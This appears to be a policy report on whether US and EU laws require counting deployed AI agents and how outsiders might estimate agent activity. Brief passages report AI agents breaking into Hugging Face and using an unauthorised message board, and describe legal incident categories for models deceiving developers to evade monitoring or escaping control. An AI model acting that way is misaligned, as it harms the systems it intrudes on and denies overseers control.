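None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company to report how many agents it runs or how long they run. Reporting duties as of December 2026 mostly concern how developers trained their largest models and what risks those models pose. Some rules rely on user counts, which don't show how many agents are running because one user can start any number of them.

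One example can test all of these rules. A delivery company starts a million agents in one week to rebook late parcels. Each runs for ten minutes on a large model whose developer has already filed every legally required report on the model. The agents run for about 167,000 hours, with an average of about 1,000 running at once. If each agent writes 35 tokens a second and reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, they process about 546 billion tokens. At the earlier estimates of $50 to $71 per agent-hour, the company would pay $8 to $12 million.

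### A US rule that never took effect

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models and from owners of large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed companies in January 2024. That September it proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

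- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication)
- acquiring or building a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits a second

The limit for clusters corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting 16-bit calculations. After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions about its training activities, who held the finished model, how the company protected it, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer. Once it had nothing new to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

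Under this rule, the delivery company would have reported nothing. It trains no models, and even if it owned the chips its agents needed, it would have only 200 to 1,000 chips, assuming one to five agents per chip. The developer wouldn't have had to report the agents either, because running a finished model was not one of the two activities. The bureau could have added questions about use, since its list of topics was a minimum, but companies didn't have to report use unless asked.

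The reports on clusters would have been more useful for counting agents, because the owners would have given the government figures and locations directly. Estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run start from sales data instead. But the government would have kept the owners' figures confidential.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. It doesn't appear to have finalised a related proposal from January 2024 either. That proposal would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have covered a domestic company running a million agents, because it applied only to foreign customers and to training.

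### Why training thresholds miss later use

Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can calculate it before release. But the figure does not depend on how much people use the model afterwards. If two developers each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, they report the same number, even if one model answers a few thousand questions a day and the other runs millions of agents.

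Counting the computing used to run agents towards the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not help much. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. If the delivery company's model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the million agents need about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or roughly a thousandth of the threshold. The company could run that many agents every week for 17 years before reaching it. The true figure is probably lower, because rereading stored text takes less computation.

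A training threshold also tends to exempt the models that could run in the largest numbers, because small models take less computing both to train and to run.

Agents' work does count when it is part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. The bureau's definition of training included this, and so do the newer state laws. If a developer had a million agents practise rebooking parcels and trained its model on their attempts, the computing would count towards the threshold, but it would not count if the agents did the same million runs for a paying customer.

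### Model thresholds and user counts in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. A developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer takes on further duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025. The developer notifies the Commission only once per model, so the delivery company's week would not lead to another notification.

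The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some criteria relate to agents, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and others concern how widely people use it. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but with no fixed threshold.

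The number of registered users is a poor measure of the number of agents. The delivery company is one business user whether it starts one agent or a million, because all of the agents send their requests through its account. 10,000 restaurants would meet the business criterion even if each one only translated a menu once a month. The criteria only help the Commission decide which models to designate, so they don't require regular reports of user numbers.

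The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, including those used to screen job applicants. A provider must register its system before selling it or putting it into service. The entry lists the provider's details, the system's purpose, whether it is still on the market and the countries where it is available. Public authorities that use such systems must also register. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most of the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

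Rebooking parcels is unlikely to be a high-risk use. If the company's agents screened job applicants instead, the database would contain one entry for the system once the rules took effect, but no record of how often it ran. A high-risk system must also log events automatically, and the company would have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An investigator could count the runs from those logs while they still existed, although no authority would have received a total.

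The EU's Digital Services Act does require most online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU every six months. The largest, with at least 45 million, face stricter rules. The delivery company doesn't run a platform, so it wouldn't have to publish a count. If its agents used an online marketplace through the company's account, they would add at most one user to the marketplace's total, or possibly none, because the law's preamble allows platforms to leave out bots they can identify without extra tracking.

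### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Many of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

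The delivery company isn't a frontier developer, so it would have nothing to report. Its supplier has to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Deploying means making the model available to others, which the supplier did before the company started its agents. The report includes details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. It doesn't have to include any measure of use.

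Better software around a model could let each agent start a hundred subagents without changing the model. This would probably not require a new transparency report. Large developers also set their own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

A large developer that ran the million agents for its own purposes would come closer to having a duty to report. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model escaping its developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

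A developer could reasonably mention the number of agents in such a summary, since a million unattended agents may pose more risk than a hundred. But it only has to summarise the assessments it has made, and it can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The office accepts these summaries through a confidential channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public would not see any count of agents they included.

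Frontier developers of any size also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
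- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

The number of agents involved does not affect whether an event qualifies, so a million agents that finished their work without incident would not qualify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. No deaths or injuries were reported, so the attack would most likely have to qualify under the last category. It would do so only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and their conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

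A developer that reports an incident must give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer could therefore describe an attack by 1,200 agents without saying how many there were.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. The final text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses largely the same definitions as California's, including the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds. Frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least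 partly in New York.

New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The portal was open by November 2026, and the department wants developers to register by 1 January, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The registry will identify the companies behind the models but not configured agents or instances. The delivery company doesn't have to register, and its million agents would not change its supplier's entry.

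Large developers must also send the new office quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review, so one for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can request a different schedule, but the office must agree to it, which is not required in California.

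New York's law may allow the office to require usage figures, such as total agent-hours, because the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office" in addition to the items listed in the law. Developers might object that the legislature intended a register of companies. A figure updated every two years would be of little use anyway. From 2028 the office must also send the governor and senior legislators an annual report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

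Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the Illinois law has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of developers' compliance with safety rules. Auditors might need to examine logs of agents' activity to check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. But these audits would not count how much agents are used, and duties like California's would not require the delivery company's agents to be reported separately.

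| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report, and in what unit | How often | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule proposed in 2024 | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | Every quarter | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers, to the European Commission | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Once per model, within two weeks | In force |
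| EU AI Act: high-risk database | Providers and public authorities, to an EU database | Each system for a listed use | Before sale or use | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU Digital Services Act | Most online platforms and search engines, to the public | Average monthly active users | Every six months | In force |
| California's SB 53: internal use | Large frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | In force |
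| California's SB 53: incidents | Frontier developers, to the same office | Each critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act: registration | Large frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Every two years, and after material changes | Portal open, in force from 1 January 2027 |
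| New York's RAISE Act: internal use and incidents | Large frontier developers for internal use, all frontier developers for incidents, to the same department | As in California | Every quarter for internal use, 72 hours for incidents | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Similar to California, with independent audits | Similar to California | In force from the start of 2027 |

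### Other rules on registering AI systems

Governments have created other registers of AI, but these list systems rather than individual runs. According to the California Legislature's summary, state law requires California's technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A million agents started from one such system would add at most one entry. Since 2022, China has required companies whose services could influence public opinion to file details of certain algorithms with its internet regulator. Each filing covers an algorithm or service, however often people use it.

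Financial regulation comes closer to requiring records of what individual agents do. Under EU trading rules, exchanges must record which algorithm, if any, was responsible for each order. If the million agents traded shares, an investigator could trace each order to an algorithm. But thousands of runs could share one identifier, so the records would give a more reliable count of orders than of agents.

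### Cloud providers as record-keepers

One proposal for filling the gap is to have cloud companies keep the records. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that companies that rent out computing power should help enforce AI rules, partly by keeping records that give governments a better view of what is happening. A cloud company already knows who its customers are and how many chips each one rents. They say it could often also work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used, without looking at the customer's data.

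For the delivery company, the result would depend on how it gets access to the model. If it rents chips and runs a freely available model on them, the cloud company could record that one customer used several hundred chips for a week to run a model. Regulators could then estimate the number of agents as they would for any other known stock of chips. But if the delivery company uses the developer's API, the cloud company's customer is the developer. The million agents' use would be recorded only as part of a much larger total that includes the developer's other customers, and the delivery company's name would not appear.

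Cloud records are therefore more useful for finding large operators who run their own models than for counting a major developer's customers. To cover both groups, a government would also need records from developers.

### Government collection of usage data

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments collect data on how people use AI after its release. They argue that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, which depend on how people use it and what tools they connect to it. They compare their proposal to the US Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of medicines after approval, which can lead to new warnings or a product's withdrawal.

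The researchers list figures that governments could start requesting. Companies that host models would report total use, broken down by industry and region. Companies that build applications would report what people use them for and how much the applications use tools. Governments could also ask how many requests companies refuse and how many accounts they close.

This would capture the delivery company's week of activity, but not the number of agents. Its 546 billion tokens would appear in the host's total, under the transport industry, and the data on tool use would suggest that agents produced much of the activity. But a million ten-minute runs and 10,000 runs of nearly 17 hours each could produce the same figures. To tell them apart, a government would need to add starts and agent-hours to the list, along with rules for counting subagents and waiting time.

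Governments already collect comparable data in other industries. Stein and colleagues note that the UK's Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys under a 2017 law. They suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests, which are quicker and more flexible. But the companies that choose to answer may not be typical, so a legal duty would give more complete results.

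### Indicators of AI-run research

Some more specific proposals concern agents that do AI research inside the companies that develop them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed metrics for automated research and suggested that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues also want companies to share much more about how far they have automated their research. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

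They do not propose a law requiring companies to publish these figures. They want industry bodies and companies' own staff to press for disclosure, and would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Very few figures about agents would then be compulsory, and a company could comply fully without ever publishing how many agents work on its research.

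Fist and colleagues describe two bills in Congress that deal with internal use. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, much like the state laws, but the summaries would go to the Commerce Department. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about internal models in certain circumstances, such as when a model has shown, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research.

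Suppose a developer started the million agents on its own research. Under the first bill, the developer might mention them in a summary if it considered their number relevant to its assessment. The second bill might require a report on what the model had shown it could do. But the model's ability triggers that report, so one impressive run could be enough, and a million would not necessarily lead to a larger or more detailed report.

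### Objections to compulsory reporting

Reporting would probably be a modest burden on large developers. In the Federal Register, the bureau estimated that its quarterly survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, and it expected no more than 15 of them. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. A developer that bills a customer $8 million for a week of agents already has detailed records of that customer's tokens. Reporting how many runs start would take more work, because developers can't yet reliably link API requests into runs. Smaller companies would find any such duty harder to meet, which is a good reason to exempt them.

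Usage figures can also reveal trade secrets. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that figures by industry or region could show competitors where there are customers to win. They also argue that publishing some figures could encourage competition, and that complete secrecy risks letting a regulator put companies' interests above public safety. Fist and colleagues argue that most leading developers already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would reveal little. They accept that details of new breakthroughs may need to stay secret.

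The California and New York laws show how a compromise could work. Developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A law on usage could similarly require developers to give regulators exact figures, with only industry totals made public. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a total number of agents than for a training method, which competitors could copy.

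Customers' privacy is at greater risk if governments collect the text of conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting anonymised chats only with users' consent, but people who know that someone will read their chats may behave differently, and those who agree to share may not be typical. Counts of agents don't require any text, but they can still expose a business customer. If only one delivery company in a region runs agents on this scale, a published total for that industry and region would reveal its activity. Statistical offices usually withhold such figures. The regulator could still see them, but the public would lose data on the unusual operators that might interest safety researchers.

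Companies may also change their behaviour to stay below a threshold. Suppose the law required a report from anyone who started more than 100,000 agents in a week. The delivery company could avoid reporting by having each agent rebook eleven parcels in a row instead of one. It would then do the same work with about 91,000 agents, each running for 110 minutes. A threshold in agent-hours would be harder to avoid, because the total would stay at about 167,000. The company could also divide the work among subsidiaries, but lawmakers could prevent that by counting affiliates together, as California and New York do for revenue.

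Reports can also mislead without being false. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to report misuse gives a company a reason to look for less of it. Similarly, a company that had to report unattended agents could ask an employee to click "approve" once an hour and describe its agents as supervised. Penalties for false statements would do little to prevent this, so regulators would need definitions that specify what supervision involves and auditors who could compare the reports with logs.

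Freely available models are the hardest for a reporting law to cover. If an operator rents chips from a cloud company, that company can keep records, but an operator with its own hardware may be the only party that knows what its agents do. Stein and colleagues accept that collecting data at scale would be difficult if many small operators ran such models themselves. A reporting law would therefore give a much more complete count of agents running on the leading closed models than of those running on freely available ones.

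## What can outsiders measure without the developers' logs?

Outsiders with no logs and no legal right to a report can survey companies about their agents, search public software projects for traces that agents leave, and study requests to websites. Estimates from chip sales cover more activity than any of these methods, but they only show how many agents could run, whereas surveys and traces provide evidence of agents that people actually use.

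### What companies tell pollsters

Pan and colleagues received survey responses from 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 who described a system in use or on trial. They also interviewed 20 teams, starting with their own contacts. Every survey question was optional, so some results rest on fewer answers. The earlier 66% figure for response times comes from 53 people. It would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points with a random sample, but the real error could be larger because the researchers recruited through conferences, online courses and social media.

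The study didn't estimate how many agents exist. Its results suggest that a total would be a poor measure of use, since 43% of the systems served hundreds of users and 26% served from tens of thousands to more than a million a day.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, has published a much bolder estimate. Its *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) puts the number of agents in US and UK businesses at 7,239,650, based on a poll of 750 technology leaders. The announcement doesn't explain the calculation, but CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) describes how Gravitee reached an earlier total of about three million. Businesses in a December 2025 poll had an average of 36.9 agents each. Gravitee multiplied this by government estimates of the number of businesses with at least 250 employees, 8,250 in the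 UK and 77,000 in the US.

The newer total almost certainly comes from the same method. Mitchell (2026), in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, gives the British part, which leaves 6,526,520 for the US. Both numbers divide exactly:

*8,250 × 86.44 = 713,130*

*77,000 × 84.76 = 6,526,520*

The seven-digit total therefore comes from multiplying two averages, each rounded to two decimal places, by two rough counts of businesses. If the US count is rounded to the nearest thousand, it could be off by up to 500 businesses, which would change the total by about 42,000.

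The averages are much less certain than that. Suppose 500 of the respondents were American and the standard deviation was 150 agents per business, which is modest for a number that can run from zero to tens of thousands. The margin of error on the US total would be about plus or minus a million. A single American respondent with 37,000 agents, as many as Prosus has, would add about 5.7 million to that total. A fair summary of the poll would be "several million, depending on what counts as an agent."

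Jitterbit, a vendor of automation software, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers on three continents and reports a much lower average than Gravitee's, 28 agents per business. Multiplying that average by Gravitee's counts of businesses would give 2.4 million agents instead of 7.2 million.

Gravitee also claims that the number of agents is doubling every six months, but its two polls may not be comparable. According to IT Brief UK, the earlier poll included chief information officers and platform leaders. Gravitee says it surveyed chief technology officers and vice presidents of engineering for the later one, and they may know about more of their companies' agents than the earlier respondents did.

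Definitions matter even more for forecasts. Gartner (2026) predicts that large companies will go from fewer than 15 agents each in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, a 10,000-fold increase that means doubling roughly every 12 weeks. Its 2025 figure is lower than the average of 36.9 in Gravitee's December 2025 poll, even though that average is meant to represent businesses with as few as 250 employees. The world's largest companies would be unlikely to have fewer agents than much smaller ones, so Gartner and Gravitee were probably counting different things.

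A looser definition of an agent could explain much of the predicted growth, since a company with 75,000 staff would reach 150,000 agents if each employee saved two set-ups and these counted as agents. Gartner doesn't define an agent, but it advises companies to find agents that employees built without approval and to retire redundant ones, which suggests that the 2028 figure includes such set-ups. The forecast counts configured agents either way, so it doesn't indicate how many runs to expect.

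### Marks in public code

Researchers can look for coding agents in the history of public software projects instead of relying on people's answers. A project's history consists of commits, which are saved changes with an author and a message, and agents often leave marks in them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists these marks by tool, and most of them are easy to remove.

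| Mark | Example | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Author's account | A commit from Devin's own account | The agent commits under the developer's name |
| Text in the commit message | A line that names Claude as co-author | The developer turns the line off |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" after a developer's name | The developer leaves it out |
| Configuration or guidance file | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | The developer keeps the file private |
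| Branch name or label | A branch that starts with `claude/` | The developer changes the name |

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for several of these marks in more than 180 million code repositories. In a snapshot from autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for Claude's own account, the kind of mark most earlier studies relied on, would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others had a line in the commit message that identified Claude Code.

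The choice between counting commits and counting pull requests matters just as much, because a search of commits alone would suggest that hardly anyone used Codex. The commit data contain 843 commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code, while a separate dataset of pull requests contains 814,522 from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Codex's work usually reaches a project through a pull request, and the agent's name disappears when maintainers combine the request's commits into one. Claude Code more often commits directly.

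Searching pull requests and searching commits also give different impressions of what agents do. Devin, an agent from another company, contributes through both. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits.

Some marks lead to false detections. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand and found that those based on text in commit messages were correct in 75% of cases in the autumn snapshot and 90.5% in the next one. Searches of authors' names also picked up people called Claude. A configuration file shows only that someone prepared to use an agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's mark in the same snapshot.

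Agents are much more common in new projects. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found marks of coding agents in 72% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of 127,670 older ones. In 1,511 of the new projects, the only evidence in the files was the name of a missing agent file on the list of files for the version-control software to ignore.

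The sample favours busy projects, because each needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars from other users. Agents can help a young project reach those thresholds quickly, so the 72% may be too high for new projects in general.

The measured share of commits that come from agents is probably too low. *Agentic Much?* (2026), the team's earlier study, notes that developers can disable the marks in commits through an agent's settings. In the later study, the median unmarked commit added ten lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people had become so much more productive. They suspect that agents wrote many of the unmarked commits, but acknowledge that this needs further study. New projects may also have larger commits because developers are writing the first version of the code.

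None of these figures can be converted into a number of runs, because one run may produce ten commits or none, and a project counts once whether an agent changed a single line or wrote all of it. Most importantly, the figures leave out private work. Khosravani and Mockus found that the agents they tracked through commits made more than 320,000 commits a month at their peak, while Copilot's records for one week in June 2026 contain 13.5 million sessions.

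### Requests to websites

Agents that shop, search or fill in forms leave records at the sites they visit. Security companies such as DataDome and HUMAN Security, and content networks such as Cloudflare, handle or screen traffic for many sites at once, so they can recognise patterns that a single site would miss. They have several ways to identify an agent:

- Software sends a user-agent string, a short text that gives its name and version. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists strings such as `ChatGPT-User`. Anyone can copy one, and an agent in an ordinary browser may send the same string as a person.
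- Some AI companies publish the internet addresses that their agents use, so a site can check whether a request really came from them. This doesn't work for Claude Code on a user's own computer.
- An agent may load pages at a speed or in an order that is unusual for a person. Detection companies can estimate from such behaviour that software is in control, but they may mistake a person for an agent or the reverse.
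- An agent's operator can sign its requests, which is much harder to fake.

Signed requests work like the signed passes described for registries, and sites check each signature with the operator's published public key. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this. HUMAN Security uses signatures to help verify Muse, Meta's personal agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. A signature shows which operator sent a request, but if Meta signed all of Muse's requests with one key, sites would need an identifier for each run to tell the runs apart.

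Published totals often combine agents with other software. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Crawlers collect pages for purposes such as training models and building search indexes, and most don't fit this report's definition of an agent. Agentic browsers, which carry out tasks for users, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the average monthly total.

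| Measurement | What it includes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, around June 2026 | All bots, with or without AI | 57.6% of web requests |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | AI bots other than Google's main crawler | 4.2% of requests for HTML pages |
| DataDome, third quarter of 2026 | AI crawlers and agents | Nearly 25 billion requests |
| DataDome, September 2026 | Agentic browsers | 58.2 million requests |

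The first row comes from IBM's *The web's top user?* and the second from Cloudflare itself. Bots' majority of web traffic isn't evidence that agents outnumber people online. Growth rates can also mislead. Fortune (2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that traffic from agents that act on websites grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. Such growth was possible because there had been so little of this traffic before, and training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

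HUMAN Security's monthly figures exclude crawlers, which makes them more useful for comparing agents. In October 2026, Muse made 59% of the agent requests that reached the company's customers. Three OpenAI agents together made about 30%, and Claude's extension for the Chrome browser made 3.5%. The Claude extension's requests had risen by 30% since September, but its share had halved because total requests grew 2.6-fold.

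The ranking of the largest agents depends on who measures it. For September, HUMAN Security put Muse first with 40% and ChatGPT Agent second with 28.5%. DataDome put ChatGPT's cloud browser first and Muse at 33%. The companies protect different sites and may define the category differently. HUMAN Security has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic it observed in 2025 involved retail, media or travel. An agent that works only in a company's internal database would not appear in these figures.

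Some agents are also easier to recognise than others. Muse runs on Meta's servers, and 99.3% of the requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, which few people browse from. An agent in someone's own browser uses that person's home or office connection, which makes it harder to distinguish from a person. Muse's true share may therefore be lower than its measured share.

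The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of runs. DataDome's 58.2 million requests represent about 1.2 million runs if each run loads 50 pages on protected sites, or 11.6 million if each loads five.

### Tokens that pass through a router

A model router such as OpenRouter can publish usage totals without developers' help. Its split of tokens between agents and people, described earlier, is useful because it covers models from competing developers in one unit. But one customer key may belong to a hobbyist or to a product with thousands of users, so the data don't show how many agents or even operators there are.

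The larger problem is that OpenRouter's data omit customers who send requests straight to a developer, people who use Claude Code or Codex through an ordinary subscription, developers' own staff, and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. If the 8.7 trillion tokens that OpenRouter attributes to agents or people are a daily average, they are about 2% of Exponential View's estimate for all providers, which works out at roughly 440 trillion a day. Copilot alone handled between 6 and 14 trillion a day in its June sample.

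The remaining 98% probably looks different. People choose a router partly so they can switch between models easily, so OpenRouter's traffic should lean towards cheaper models and customers who build their own software. Its data are better for tracking changes among those customers than for estimating worldwide use.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much is missing from both. Ecologists do this to count animals, using a method called capture-recapture. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then make a second catch and check what share are already marked.

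Suppose a public registry lists 400 operators of agents, and a group of websites has received signed requests from 300 operators. Sixty operators are on both lists, so the websites found 60 of the 400 registered operators, or 15%. If they found the same share of all operators, their 300 must be 15% of the total, which makes 2,000:

*estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000*

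The lists include only 640 different operators, so if the total is about 2,000, as estimated, about 1,360 are missing from both. Chance alone would give a range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400 for the total.

The estimate is reliable only if being on one list doesn't affect an operator's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful, because a company that signs its requests is probably also more willing to register. If this raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate would fall to 1,000. The estimate would also leave out operators who avoid both registration and signatures. Matching errors usually raise the estimate. If 15 of the 60 shared operators used different names on the two lists, the analyst would find only 45 matches and estimate about 2,670 operators.

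On GitHub, for example, Khosravani and Mockus found 7,102 repositories with Claude Code commits for December 2024 to July 2025, while the pull-request dataset had 1,915. Of the 7,102, 79% were missing from the pull-request list, so about 1,490 were on both. The combined lists contain roughly 7,500 repositories, and the formula gives a total of about 9,100. That total is probably too low, because busy projects are more likely to appear on both lists and projects that removed every mark can't appear on either.

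The method doesn't work for Codex. The pull-request list has 84,704 repositories, and only 37 of them are on the commit list. Khosravani and Mockus give the length of the commit list as 102 in one place and 201 in another, so the formula gives an estimate of about 230,000 or 460,000 repositories. The overlap is tiny because using a pull request tends to erase the mark in the commits, so it isn't evidence of hundreds of thousands of undiscovered repositories.

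Capture-recapture can work for operators and configured agents because they usually last long enough to appear on two lists. For example, a company could compare the agents in its registry with those found by a scan of its computers. Both lists should cover nearly the same period, since agents created or deleted between them would reduce the overlap.

Instances rarely last long enough for an observer to identify them twice. Suppose 1,000 agents are running at any moment, each for ten minutes, with start times spread evenly. An observer identifies 400 of the agents running at noon and 300 of the agents running at a later time.

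| Time of second observation | Noon's 1,000 runs still going | Expected number on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 12:05 | 500 | 60 | 2,000 |
| 12:09 | 100 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 12:10 or later | 0 | 0 | None, because the formula divides by zero |

The lists at 12:05 have the same sizes and overlap as the operator lists, so they also give an estimate of 2,000. But 1,000 agents are still running at once, and 1,500 have run at some point since noon, so the estimate matches neither total. If the observer waits four more minutes, the estimate rises fivefold even though activity has not changed. If runs lasted 45 seconds, lists taken even one minute apart would have no agents in common.

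Ecologists have versions of capture-recapture for populations in which animals are born and die between catches, but these require some animals to survive from one catch to the next. For short runs, an analyst would need two records that cover the same whole period, such as a product maker's log and a tool provider's, with the same run identifier in both. Websites and pollsters don't have that identifier, and an operator that supplied it could count the runs directly.
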